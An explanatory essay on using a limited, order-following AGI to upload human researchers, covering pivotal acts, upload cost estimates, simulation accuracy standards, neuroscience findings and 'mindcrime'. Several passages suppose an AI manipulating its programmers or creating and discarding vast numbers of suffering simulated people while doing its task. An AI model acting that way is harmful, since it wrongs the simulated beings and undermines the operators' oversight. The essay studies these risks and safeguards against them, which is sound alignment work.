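# Faithful simulation of human minds as a task for a limited AGI

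## The task and the reasons for proposing it

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technique for copying the information in a brain onto a computer and running the copy as a program. LessWrong's *Whole Brain Emulation* notes that people usually call this mind uploading when the brain belongs to a particular person. The running copy is called an upload. Nobody has yet made an upload of a human, or even of a mouse.

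In *Faithful simulation* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how people with an order-following artificial general intelligence (AGI) could tell it to scan a human brain and simulate it accurately enough that the simulated person is not "crazy or psychotic". Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. The piece, dated 14 April, is a short page on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment (roughly, the problem of building AI systems that it is a good idea to run). In this problem, the AI does the neuroscience, and the humans have to describe success well enough that a very capable machine working to their description produces the person they wanted and not a damaged version.

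### An AI that takes orders

The limited AGI considered here is a Task AGI, which Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines as a general AI that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can finish with a bounded amount of effort. Painting one car pink is such a task, but an AI with the goal of making the world as good as possible would always have a reason to do more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an AI that follows orders a genie and contrasts it with a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own judgement.

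A genie might be easier to make safe for several reasons. It can ask its users questions before and during the work, at least when it notices that an order is ambiguous. Its builders can limit its abilities to what the job needs, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. They also only have to describe the job. An adequate description of "cure cancer", with no dead patients or other nasty side effects, is hard to write, but probably easier than one of everything people value. Arbital describes the hoped-for improvement as going from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". One drawback is that a machine that does what its users ask will tempt them for as long as they have it.

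Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in the comments on Arbital that the restriction adds little safety. A genie must consult its users on every medium- or long-term decision, which he expected to become impractical quickly. He also doubted that an AI could obey "do no harm" without predicting what its users would call harm. Yudkowsky replied that a cautious AI could make a burrito without being able to predict what anyone would think of the long-run effects of AI burrito-making. He also gave a probability of more than 50% that a sovereign is much harder to build.

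Christiano's worry about constant consultation is weaker for uploading than for most uses of a genie. Uploading is one very large order, and when the AI has finished, the long-term decisions go back to people, who then have far more time to make them. His worry about harm still fully applies, because an order to upload somebody is only as good as its description of what counts as a bad upload.

### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

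The case for using a limited AGI for uploading rests on the idea of a pivotal act, which Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, the term covers actions that secure a win or drastically raise the probability of one. The definition is deliberately strict because almost any project could be said to affect the far future through a long enough chain of small effects. Curing cancer doesn't qualify, because AI development would continue as before.

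Uploading passes this test in an example on the same page. The AI in the example can build molecular nanotechnology (machinery that works at the scale of single molecules) but cannot model human minds in any great detail. Its operators ask it for a machine that will scan people's brains and run the copies very fast, with as little simulation error as possible. The AI works out how to do this without simulating whole brains as test cases. The operators then upload, say, fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed.

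Fifty people at that speed do 500,000 researcher-years of work in a calendar year, and each of them lives through about 27 years a day. The time per person probably matters more than the total, because a lot of research has to happen in sequence. Somebody tries an idea, finds out what is wrong with it and starts again. Half a million living alignment researchers would match the total in a year, but each would have only that one year to think.

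Arbital grants that the fifty uploaded researchers might still fail, but it counts uploading as pivotal because it changes what the outcome depends on. By default, the researchers are in an equal-speed race with everyone else building AI, but as uploads they would have practically unlimited time to check their work. The page compares the situation to dealing cards until an ace turns up, where the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for fatal. A card that changes the aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal even though the game continues, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is very welcome but not pivotal. It also matters that nothing could substitute for the AI's uploads, which would be the only ones anywhere, whereas a new theorem joins a large pool of mathematics to which many other people contribute.

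### The same plan on present-day chips

Damon Binder (2026), in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, estimated what uploads would cost on the chips AI companies use now. Binder has worked on biosecurity at the funder Open Philanthropy and posts as djbinder. He wrote the memo with an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, which produced most of the appendices containing the detailed estimates, so those estimates deserve a wide margin of error. He relied for the neuroscience mainly on the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey that Max Schons and Isaak Freeman began in 2024.

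A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and a simulation has to keep the state of all of them in fast memory. Binder estimates that this takes 1 to 3.5 petabytes, depending on how many weak synapses can be left out. Simulating one person would therefore require 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

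Speed is the worse problem. The simulation has to update every neuron once for each tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and all the chips must finish and swap results before the next step can start. At normal speed, each step must finish within 100 microseconds. At five times normal speed the limit is 20 microseconds, and the arithmetic alone takes about 11. At ten times the limit is 10, which is too short even for the arithmetic. So Binder expects uploads to run at up to about 5 times real time, and adding more chips raises the cost of each upload.

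On those figures, the fifty researchers produce 250 researcher-years a year, not 500,000. Running them would cost roughly $9 billion to $35 billion a year, or $35 million to $140 million per researcher-year, and would require between half a million and two million chips. Hiring 250 people would cost a tiny fraction as much. It would also avoid killing the people scanned, since the scanning methods that Binder considers workable all destroy the brain. A month's head start would give each upload five months of thinking, which is useful but far less than in the Arbital example, and it plainly doesn't meet the definition of a pivotal act.

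Binder also thinks uploads would come too late. He expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons guessed that a first human emulation might arrive by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, but said he could be off by 20 to 50 years. Superintelligent help would speed things up, but some steps are physical and must be done in order, from establishing the rules by which neurons respond and change, to testing the whole procedure on mice, to scanning a human. Binder estimates a total of about six months if nearly everything works the first time, and more realistically over a year.

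Most of the published forecasts concern a brain whose synapses are frozen, which might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form a memory. Such an upload would be useless for this plan, because 833 years of research requires learning. The rules by which synapses change over hours and days are also the part of the problem that neuroscientists understand least, and where small chemical differences seem to alter personality most.

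Binder's memo also argues that the safety case for uploads is weak. A slightly wrong learning rule might yield a person who is "effectively drunk or insane". Even a perfect copy would wake up in circumstances no human has faced, and an ordinary decent person might not stay trustworthy in them. Developers can also look inside a language model much more easily than inside a brain, and they will have put far more effort into testing it. Unlike the cost estimates, these points don't depend on which computer runs the upload.

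### If the AI designs the equipment

The cost estimates do depend on the hardware assumed. Arbital's 2016 page *Faithful simulation* allows for a scanner built with molecular nanotechnology and for nanocomputers to run the upload, which only has to run fast enough to be worthwhile. Binder's speed limit comes from spreading one brain over thousands of networked chips. At 10,000 times normal speed, a step would have to finish in 10 nanoseconds, in which light travels about three metres. That rules out a warehouse full of GPUs, but it doesn't obviously rule out a very dense computer the size of a desk, though nobody knows how to build one.

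Binder discusses exotic scanners in the memo but doubts them. A scan has to resolve features about 15 nanometres across throughout 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue and extract petabytes of information specific to one person. No known physical channel could carry that much information out of a living brain without damaging it. Binder mentions nanobots only in passing, and says he hasn't tried very hard to work out what a superintelligence might come up with.

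This seems a good argument against scanning people alive, but a much weaker one against slicing up a preserved brain, where the obstacle is mostly the number of instruments. Binder estimates that 16,000 microscopes could do the job in a year and twelve times as many could do it in a month, though the chemistry would take at least several weeks. An AI that can mass-produce small machines is well placed to remove that obstacle. Biology is harder to speed up, unless molecular simulations can replace most of the experiments, because neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature before anyone can measure how they change.

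The plan needs a great deal of new neuroscience and at least two inventions far beyond present engineering, a scanner and a computer. An AI that can deliver all of this may not be "limited" in any sense that matters.

### Whether it would help

The argument against the task is that a computer able to run a human mind could run some other mind faster and with less computation, because brains did not evolve to be efficient programs. By the time anyone can run researchers at 10,000 times normal speed, better-than-human AI is therefore already possible on the same hardware, so the danger arrives before the uploads do. The neuroscience adds to the risk. Arbital's list of existential catastrophes includes a brain scan so detailed that it reveals the brain's algorithms and quickly leads to brain-like AI with the wrong goals. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* applies a similar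 worry to research today. On this view, solving nearly everything about emulation would be great, but solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of it would be quite bad, because the partial results would feed into AI capabilities, and a research programme is much more likely to end up in that range.

Supporters can answer part of this. How dangerous an AI is depends on what it is good at, and the AI in the example is very good at engineering matter but deliberately poor at modelling people. It can design a fast computer without understanding the people who will use it. Neuroscience is a harder case, because the AI has to understand neurons well enough to copy them. An AI with nanotechnology could also kill everyone without understanding people, so the restriction mainly protects against manipulation, and the builders would still have to get the rest of the AI's behaviour right.

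The speed-up does shorten the lead that the group with the uploads needs over its rivals, since the lead only has to last until the uploads finish. If they need a few centuries each, a lead of a few weeks is enough at 10,000 times normal speed. At five times normal speed, the group would need a lead of decades, longer than anyone has ever held in AI.

Some people who think a pivotal act is necessary still like this one, largely because the alternatives look worse. One stock alternative, destroying all the world's GPUs, is violent and would meet resistance. Thousands of very fast copies of the best available thinkers could instead monitor AI projects worldwide and intervene narrowly before something dangerous happened. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work*, a dialogue about a proposal to get human uploads before 2040, argues more simply that one need not slow AI down or make alignment researchers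 more productive if one can just run them faster, and that a copy of a human plausibly comes with a better guarantee about its values than a language model does. Binder rejects that last comparison, which is probably the main crux. If AI systems become easier to check than people, most of the reason for uploading people goes away.

Another, more pessimistic objection is that the uploads would probably fail even if they were fast and sane. Ordinary researchers given a hundred years may still settle on a solution that sounds right but isn't, because extra time helps much less with mistakes they aren't clever enough to see than with mistakes they can eventually notice.

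Yudkowsky's later version of the plan changes who gets uploaded. All Israel News' *Prominent transhumanist on Artificial General Intelligence* quotes an interview in which he gives the job to "intelligence-augmented humans". He said they would probably build a "super engineer" and maybe use it to upload themselves and work for another thousand years while a day or three days went by outside. That implies a speed of roughly 120,000 to 365,000 times normal, well over ten times the figure on Arbital. He keeps the engineering AI and the fast uploads, but now wants smarter people to create both, after a worldwide halt to AGI development, so the uploads would no longer be racing anybody.

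## Stating how accurate the simulation must be

An order to upload somebody needs an accuracy standard, and Yudkowsky starts from what the users want the upload for. Let D be a physical process that would produce valuable, trustworthy information if it ran long enough in a specified environment. Here D is a researcher's brain, working on alignment in decent conditions. Let S_D be a simulation of D that runs faster than D could. The simulation is adequate if using it in place of D yields nearly the same expected value:

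|E[V(S_D)] − E[V(D)]| ≤ ε

V is the value, by the users' standards, of what happens once they rely on the results. E is the expectation, the average over possible outcomes weighted by probability. The small number ε (epsilon) is the difference the users will tolerate.

The formula limits the expected loss from using the simulation instead of the real researcher, regardless of how closely the two resemble each other. An upload that has forgotten every song it knew might still pass, but a near-perfect copy would fail if it had started lying to its colleagues. For example, suppose honest research is worth 1 and sabotaged research is worth −1. If the real researcher would certainly be honest and the simulation has probability p of sabotaging the research, the expected loss is 2p. With ε at 0.01, p can be at most 0.5%.

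The formula also rules out a simulation that does much better than the original. This seems a sensible precaution, even if it looks odd in a rule about value, because an AI allowed to improve people could change almost anything about them.

At 10,000 times normal speed, an upload does about 833 years of work in a month, and no living brain lasts that long. The users would therefore have to define D as a brain that somehow doesn't age, or compare only the first few decades.

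### Adequate for what

The philosopher of science Wendy Parker (2020) made a similar argument about models in general in *Model Evaluation*, saying that scientists should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a purpose. In her weaker sense, a model is adequate if using it on one occasion achieves the purpose. In her stronger sense, it is adequate if people who use it in a given way and in given circumstances are very likely to succeed. The upload plan needs assurance that its model is adequate in the stronger sense, even though the users may get only one occasion to use it.

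On Parker's account, a model's adequacy depends on the user, the method and the circumstances as well as on what it models. For example, a simplification in a model might amplify errors that are common in its input data, so the model fails with those data but works with better ones. A neuron model that works with a perfect brain scan could fail in this way with a real one.

Her examples have fairly narrow purposes, such as predicting whether a hurricane's storm surge will exceed a dangerous level in the next 48 hours, so forecasters can say exactly what success would be. But an uploaded researcher's purpose is open-ended, and nobody can list in advance all the abilities and scruples the work will require. A full statement of V would therefore have to include much of what people value, which a limited AI was supposed to do without.

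### A simpler standard

To avoid this problem, Yudkowsky looks for a standard of faithfulness that is simpler than adequacy but would hopefully guarantee it. He compares it to "low impact", which should be easier to define than "low bad impact" because nobody has to specify which effects are bad. A faithfulness standard would likewise forbid many changes that nobody minds, such as curing the researcher's headaches, so that nobody has to specify which changes matter.

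The standard must be strict enough to rule out a slight skew in the AI's model of serotonin, a signalling chemical in the brain, that would turn the upload into a psychopath. It must also be loose enough for the AI to simulate the brain at a level far above individual quarks, because otherwise the upload would run too slowly to be useful.

Parker's paper gives a good argument for this strategy. Evaluators can assess accuracy one aspect at a time, but they often can't assess adequacy that way, because a large error in one part of a model may cancel an error elsewhere. A standard that the AI can apply to small pieces of brain is very convenient for avoiding experiments on whole simulated people. But errors can also reinforce one another, which is a difficulty for this strategy.

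Meeting even a perfect standard of faithfulness would only show that the upload matches D. It wouldn't resolve Binder's worry that an ordinary decent person might not stay trustworthy as an upload, so choosing the right person is a separate problem.

### One extra spike

Yudkowsky rules out the most obvious standard, an exact match, because the brain is almost certainly chaotic. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow quickly until the whole state is different, as happens with weather.

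London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, measured how this growth begins in living cortex. They injected small pulses of current, shaped like the input from a single connection, into 40 neurons in the area of anaesthetised rats' cortex that handles touch signals from the whiskers. They counted how often a pulse led, within 5 milliseconds, to an extra spike, the brief electrical signal a neuron sends to others.

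After scaling the results to the size of a natural input, they estimated that one input raises the probability of a spike by 0.019. Each neuron connects to about 1,500 others, so one extra spike causes about 0.019 × 1,500 = 28 more, give or take 13. Unchecked, this growth would produce about 17 million extra spikes after five such steps. It levels off because extra signals from excitatory and inhibitory neurons increasingly cancel, but by then the detailed pattern of firing has changed.

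The team tested the estimate in ten further experiments by stimulating one neuron to fire and recording its neighbours with a 16-channel probe. They predicted that a single spike would raise the local firing rate by 0.04 to 0.08 spikes per second, and observed a rise of 0.03 to 0.065 in the first 10 to 20 milliseconds.

The figure of 17 million is an extrapolation, but the first step is well supported. Each step takes perhaps 10 to 20 milliseconds, so with any rounding error, the simulation's individual spikes would probably stop matching the original's within about a tenth of a second. The same brain, if it could start twice from almost the same state, would probably diverge from itself in the same way. The strictest reasonable requirement is therefore that the simulation behave in ways the original might have, with about the right probabilities.

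The experiment is also mildly good news for uploading. London and colleagues argued that a cortex this noisy can't store much information in the exact timing of spikes, at least for slow, higher-order computations. The cortex more likely uses average firing rates over large groups of neurons, which a simulation could reproduce without matching every spike.

That conclusion probably doesn't hold everywhere. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from awake mice using their whiskers. More than 70% of spikes came in millisecond-scale windows after a touch, and the responses often varied as little as is theoretically possible. The two results are compatible, because London and colleagues had allowed for precise timing when a stimulus changes fast. Single neurons can also matter. The introduction to *A network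 model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* describes experiments in which stimulating one neuron in a rat's touch cortex had a weak but statistically significant effect on behaviour. A faithful simulation can therefore scramble some spikes, but its builders have to work out which ones.

### Why "preserve the function" isn't enough

Chaos prevents the simulation from matching every output to every input, so somebody has to choose which features of the relationship to keep, and that choice depends on values. Yudkowsky objects to requiring only that the simulation preserve the brain's function, because a brain has any number of functions. For example, one could regard it as a machine for computing whether the total number of its synapse activations is odd or even. No simulation could preserve that function, and nobody would want it to. People do want to preserve the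 researcher's ability to reason and keep promises, but nothing in physics makes those properties the real ones.

An upload could be excellent at survival and reproduction, which natural selection shaped brains for, and still be useless for alignment research. So although a biologist might define a brain's function as whatever natural selection shaped it to do, and this would exclude parity without appealing to what the users want, it doesn't establish how accurate the upload must be. Counting everything that affects behaviour as functional doesn't help either, because in a chaotic system even a stray spike affects behaviour.

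Yudkowsky's fallback is to define function at a much lower level. The AI would need a functional model of individual neurons and synapses: what makes a neuron fire, what a synapse passes on, and how both change with use. It wouldn't need to understand reasoning or honesty, or know which details of them people consider too important to simplify. People would still have to judge what matters in a cell, for instance that the model must reproduce spikes but can leave out waste heat, but they could do this once for each type of cell.

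How detailed the model must be is an open question. According to Binder's memo, a simple model treats each neuron as a single point with a few numbers per synapse. A more realistic one divides the neuron into compartments to capture computation in its branches, which takes about 100 times as much computation. This choice could therefore decide whether the upload is fast enough to be worth making.

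### Small errors that lean the same way

The fallback assumes that if every piece is nearly right, the whole will be too. Whether this is true depends on how the errors are related.

Suppose a neuron has 10,000 inputs of equal strength, and a simulation gets each of them wrong by 1%. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be high or low, they mostly cancel, typically adding up to about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 input's worth. If they are all high or all low, they add up to 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 inputs' worth. Both simulations would pass a test that checks whether each synapse is within 1%.

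The gap between the two cases grows as the square root of the number of parts, so it is a factor of 100 for this neuron and about 13 million for the brain's 170 trillion synapses. Yudkowsky gives the example of a change to a neuron no larger than adding one phonon, the smallest unit of vibration in a material. That seems negligible next to random thermal motion, but if all such changes push some larger property of the brain in one direction, the effect could be significant. Similarly, a simulation in which every synapse releases slightly too much serotonin is much more worrying than one in which some release slightly too much and others too little.

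A partial remedy is to set a separate, tighter limit on the average error. For the neuron above, keeping the average within 0.01% would limit the systematic error to the equivalent of one input, the same as the random error. An average this small can be measured because averaging over many synapses reduces the random error.

Deciding which synapses to average over is harder. Errors that average zero across the whole brain could still be positive at every synapse that uses serotonin. Checking each chemical and cell type separately would catch that case. But if the connections favouring impulsive choices use the same chemicals as those opposing them, these checks would miss errors that slightly strengthen the first kind and weaken the second. To look for that pattern, one has to know that impulsiveness matters and where in the brain to find it. This seems to me the weakest point of the fallback,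 because deciding which combinations of errors to look for requires value judgements, even though describing a neuron does not.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A simulated fruit fly gives a real example of a systematic error. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) built a network of 172,433 neurons from the connectome, or wiring diagram, of one fly's brain and nerve cord. They took the neurons' properties from an earlier model without tuning them, and had the network control a simulated body. The simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of obstacle courses. It reached only 18% when they shuffled which neurons connected to which while keeping each neuron's number of connections, so its performance depended heavily on the exact wiring.

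But the wiring alone didn't produce the right activity. In a real fly, an odour activates 5% to 10% of the Kenyon cells, neurons central to learning about smells. In the model, with every synapse at the strength inferred from the diagram, an odour activated 68% of them, and two quite different odours produced almost the same pattern. Training the model on one odour weakened its response to a second just as much, even when the two activated entirely different receptors. The team traced the problem largely to one class of synapse in the smell pathway. Reducing its strength to 15% brought the activity close to that of a real fly and made the learning much more specific.

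Eleven types of neuron caused this error. Silencing the most influential type alone reduced the active share of Kenyon cells from 68% to 50%, and silencing any other type alone hardly changed it. From the sum of these separate effects, one would expect 40% of the cells to stay active after all eleven types were silenced, but only 3% did. An AI that tested the types only one at a time would have badly underestimated their joint effect.

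The true strength of those synapses may also not be 15%. In a second known error, the model treats a neuron that inhibits the Kenyon cells in real flies as one that excites them. Part of the correction may compensate for other mistakes, as in Parker's account of errors that cancel. The diagram also leaves some things out. The model's escape signal didn't reach the jump muscle's motor neuron until Minnick and colleagues added a connection by hand to stand in for an electrical synapse.

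Recordings of activity can supply some of the missing information. In the conference abstract *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) described experiments with pairs of artificial networks. The teacher network stood in for a brain. The student network had the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to input. The researchers then adjusted the student until it matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons.

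In an earlier talk at the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024), Beiran explained that wiring often isn't enough to determine what a network does, because networks with the same wiring can behave differently if their neurons have different properties. Training a student network with the same wiring to match the recorded activity of a small sample of neurons largely solved this problem. The student could then predict the activity of the other neurons well above chance, while a student without the wiring could not. The number of recordings needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the size of the network.

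This is encouraging for building a brain model, but "well above chance" is a low bar for preserving a person. The student's equations also had the right form from the start, which nobody can assume for a model of a real brain. A scan that destroys the brain prevents any later recording, so the AI would need earlier recordings or a way to infer each neuron's properties from preserved tissue.

Knowing what a circuit is for can also fill gaps. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, combined the wiring with a known visual task, detecting motion, and predicted how neurons respond. Being a particular alignment researcher, unlike detecting motion, is not a task one can write down.

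### Errors in the rules of learning

These results all concern activity over fairly short periods, but Binder argues in his memo that the main danger to personality lies in the rules of learning. He thinks the rules by which neurons pass on signals over milliseconds tolerate errors fairly well, since patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak. His evidence that the learning rules are more delicate comes from drugs and genetics. Antidepressants that act on serotonin alter emotional processing, benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, and changing a single amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects cognitive style.

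Binder concludes that an upload with slightly wrong learning rules would probably be coherent but would drift away from the original, much as a person changes under chronic drug exposure. It would be recognisably similar, but its learning, emotional control and personality would be altered. He adds that the errors might push it into states that no biological brain can reach, with unpredictable results.

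The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't quite isolate the effect of learning, because benzodiazepines also make people drowsy within the hour and so clearly affect ordinary signalling too. The contrast between injury and drugs may be due as much to how the error is distributed. An injury is a large error in one place, while a drug is a small error in the same direction nearly everywhere. If so, the evidence supports Yudkowsky's worry about serotonin whether or not such errors act mainly through learning.

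Learning gives errors more time to add up. If a faulty rule strengthened a group of synapses by 0.01% of their original strength each day and nothing corrected it, after 833 years they would have gained about 30 times their original strength. Random daily errors of the same size would typically add up to a change of about 5%. A week-long test would probably not detect either change.

Binder expects people to differ mostly in their wiring, not in their learning rules, so much of the work on the rules would only need to be done once. Later uploads would then take less work, but any mistake in the shared rules would affect all fifty researchers, who might drift in the same way and see nothing strange in one another.

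## Preventing harm to simulated people and other side effects

The obvious way to find mistakes like these is trial and error. The AI builds a version of the brain, runs it, watches how it behaves, changes something and tries again. This could mean running a great many brains, since twenty yes-or-no choices about how to model a synapse have 1,048,576 combinations.

Yudkowsky wants a standard of faithfulness that the AI can check without harming simulated people. If it observed millions of simulated brains for ten seconds each, it might be creating millions of people and killing them ten seconds later. The worry is that so many lives would begin and end, even though a million such runs contain only about 116 days of experience in total. Some of these people could also be terrified or in pain, because the AI runs the trials to find faulty simulations.

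One could reply that stopping a trial brain is more like losing ten seconds of memory than like dying, because the researcher it was copied from lives on. This seems fairly plausible for an accurate copy of someone who agreed beforehand, but much less so for a copy so distorted that it is effectively a different person, who never agreed.

### Mindcrime

Bostrom calls this kind of harm mindcrime. Arbital's *Mindcrime* applies the term to any case in which an AI's own thinking is itself morally harmful, for example because the AI contains trillions of suffering conscious beings. This could happen in several ways. The most important one for uploading is that the best way to predict people may be to run models of them that are also people.

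In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Yudkowsky compared predicting humans with predicting the positions of planets. Astronomers' predictions became extremely accurate once they could calculate the motion of simplified planets moment by moment. An AI trying to predict humans might likewise arrive at models detailed enough to think, and to report being conscious for much the same reasons that real people do. It might then discard trillions of these models as it rejected hypotheses. This would be harmful if the models were people, even if they weren't the same people as their subjects.

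An efficient AI may never simulate an exact individual, because it could instead use a probability distribution over what a person might do. According to Arbital, this is possible, but the calculation might still resemble a person closely enough to be one.

An AI that uploads people has to test the simulation and work out what its users would count as "crazy or psychotic", and both tasks give it a reason to model people in detail. A standard stated in terms of neurons and synapses mostly removes the second reason, which is another point in favour of faithfulness over adequacy.

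### Testing two cortical columns

Yudkowsky's preferred remedy is to test only small pieces of brain. The AI would check its simulation of single neurons and the synapses between them, then of larger groups, up to about two interacting cortical columns, which are small vertical blocks of the cerebral cortex that each contain thousands of neurons. If the simulated pieces matched the real ones, the AI would infer that a whole brain built from them would match too, without simulating a whole brain.

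If each column had 10,000 neurons, the pair would have less than an eighth as many as the simulated fruit fly described above, and about one four-millionth as many as a human brain. Few people would call the pair a person. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that significant consciousness requires significant computation and complexity. They add that many existing theories, taken literally, imply that even very simple systems are slightly conscious, but that those theories could be wrong.

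The size limit needs some additions. Serotonin, Yudkowsky's own example, comes from cells in the brainstem, so the AI would also have to test pieces from outside the cortex. The limit would also need a rule about sequences of tests, because an AI that simulated two columns at a time and passed the results on to the next two could run an entire brain while keeping every test within the limit.

Such small tests might not catch enough errors. The first whole brain to run would be the real upload, so an error they missed would harm a real person. Harming one person is still far better than running a million failed trials. The operators could pause the program, keep its saved state and try to repair the damage, as doctors would for a patient.

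### A test for programs that are not people

A more general safeguard is a nonperson predicate, which Yudkowsky proposed in the 2008 post. This test examines a program and returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It can return "don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never label a person "definitely not a person". The AI may run only programs that pass the test. The builders can use several such tests, and a program needs to pass only one.

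A test that always returned "don't know" would never wrongly clear a simulated person, but it would stop the AI from doing anything. For this task, the test has to clear simulations of synapses and cortical columns, calculations about the scanner and the computer, and whatever simple models of its users the AI needs to follow instructions. It must never clear a whole simulated human brain, even one the AI has rewritten beyond recognition. The finished upload would rightly fail the test, so the users would have to authorise it separately.

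For brain simulations, the two-column limit already works as a crude nonperson predicate. The AI's other computations are harder to screen. A size limit can't apply to all of them, because designing a scanner might take enormous calculations about molecules. The builders also can't approve a whole type of calculation if it is flexible enough to imitate any computer. Arbital gives the example that even a simulation of gravity could in principle run a person, because a large enough arrangement of orbiting bodies could act as a computer.

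The test's failures to recognise a person matter because the AI searches for the most accurate programs rather than picking them at random. If the rules forbid the best model of a human, the AI uses the next best, which is unusually likely to be a person the test missed. The test also can't work by running a program and asking whether it feels conscious, because by then the harm is done. Yudkowsky said in 2008 that he had no nontrivial predicate to offer.

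Even a perfect test for whether a simulation is a person would not protect simulated animals. A simulated mouse is not a person, but it may still be able to suffer. Binder, in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, expects developers to want to emulate at least one complete mouse brain before a human one, and perhaps monkey brains too. Bostrom and Shulman think that many animals, including monkeys, are more likely than not conscious.

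### An AI that doesn't model minds

A third approach is to restrict what the AI thinks about. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes the kind of AI used in the fifty-researcher example. Its builders prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. Besides helping to prevent mindcrime, this would make the AI bad at manipulating its programmers. It would also make it harder for the AI to improve itself, because it couldn't think much about AI minds.

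The builders could try to make an AI that notices when a problem is turning into one about minds and switches to an approved model. Alternatively, they could write an AI that doesn't modify itself and whose algorithms they fully understand, and approve each new subject before the AI models it. The second design needs a lot of human attention. If the AI asked to model something new about humans once a second, its monitors would have 86,400 requests a day to check. Both designs also have to recognise human minds in unexpected places, because almost everything people make or write reflects what somebody was thinking.

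Asking such an AI for a simulated mind isn't contradictory, though it seems odd. The AI needs to know how neurons and synapses work and how to record the ones in a particular brain, but it can do this without examining the reasoning and personality that result, just as someone can photocopy a letter in a language they can't read.

The restriction makes the AI safer to use but worse at finding the subtle damage that the users most fear. It rules out the knowledge of psychology that the AI would need to spot a pattern of small faults that makes somebody more impulsive. People would have to do the psychological checks themselves, after the upload is running. The restriction would also be somewhat harder to maintain by then, because the AI would have a complete description of a human mind and a computer able to run it.

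In a comment on Arbital, Christiano objected that the restriction would make AI much less useful while adding little safety. He thought it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss, unless the world had become very well coordinated and every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that its builders could mostly control until it started thinking about people. He thought this would be a sign of something deeply wrong, which would probably cause trouble elsewhere anyway.

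The point about cost is weaker for an AI with only this job, since most of the job is engineering. The other point is stronger, but it concerns control, and an AI could obey every instruction and still simulate a million trial brains because nobody had told it not to. Christiano answers that a well-built AI would know not to do this.

### Whether an AI can learn what counts as mindcrime

Yudkowsky argues that one would need to know which programs are people before one could safely ask a very capable AI, which is the natural way to find out. One might ask the AI to predict what humans would conclude after thinking about the question for a thousand years, perhaps, but an AI working on that question is unusually likely to simulate humans thinking about it.

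In the comments on Arbital, Christiano asked Yudkowsky to imagine the first AI that could reasonably predict his answers to questions like "Might this computation be mindcrime?" The AI could make some mistakes, as long as it flagged all mindcrime as doubtful and cleared most of the useful computations. Christiano found it implausible that such a system would itself do serious moral harm, and without that harm, the order of development is not a problem.

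Yudkowsky replied that this ability is close to the hardest thing anyone could ask of an AI. He thought that trying to get it by training on many examples might easily involve simulating trillions of Yudkowskys. An AI could have a long record of his remarks on the subject and still not know how to apply them to computer programs. He asked Christiano to say which abilities the AI would acquire, and in what order, so that nobody is harmed along the way.

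Christiano proposed giving the AI preferences about its own thinking. Even an AI with a primitive understanding could recognise that Yudkowsky would object to a literal simulation of himself, and so avoid the worst offences. It could ask about borderline cases or avoid them, as long as this isn't too burdensome. It could also consider why it is running a program, since one meant to predict what somebody will do deserves suspicion. On this view, the same intelligence that finds useful thoughts also judges which thoughts it ought to have, instead of a separate moral filter checking its plans afterwards.

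The main question is whether the AI's understanding of what to avoid grows as fast as its ability to do it. Yudkowsky expects an approximate definition of a person to miss some cases, and an AI searching for accurate predictions to find them. Christiano expects the AI to recognise when the definition has missed a case, since it would be using its full intelligence to look.

Uploading seems to be one of the easier cases for Christiano's side. The AI doesn't need deep philosophy to see that a complete simulation of a human brain might be a person, and it can ask before running anything larger than two columns. Present-day language models can also discuss which computations might be people, and their developers didn't give them this ability by simulating brains neuron by neuron. That is some evidence for Christiano, though Bostrom and Shulman think it isn't obvious whether present AI systems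 are themselves conscious to some degree. Yudkowsky's worry remains strong for the AI's other predictions, where nothing is labelled as a brain.

### Whether uploads would be conscious

All of this assumes that a computer program can be a person. Bostrom and Shulman think it can. They tentatively propose that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and that running the same program twice would produce twice as much experience. They also tentatively propose a principle of substrate non-discrimination: two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functions and the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they are made of.

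According to *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution*, a digest of news about digital minds, the neuroscientist Anil Seth won the 2025 Berggruen Prize for an essay arguing that consciousness is a property of living biological systems and not of computation. If he is right, the simulated trial brains feel nothing and mindcrime is probably not a problem for this task.

But on Seth's view, the uploads feel nothing either. The scan would destroy the brains of the fifty researchers, so if he is right, the plan would kill them and leave no conscious person in their place. Bostrom and Shulman think an emulation can count as survival, much like waking from a coma. Someone unsure which view is right has reason both to avoid running trial brains and to be very careful about whom to scan.

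### Treatment of the finished uploads

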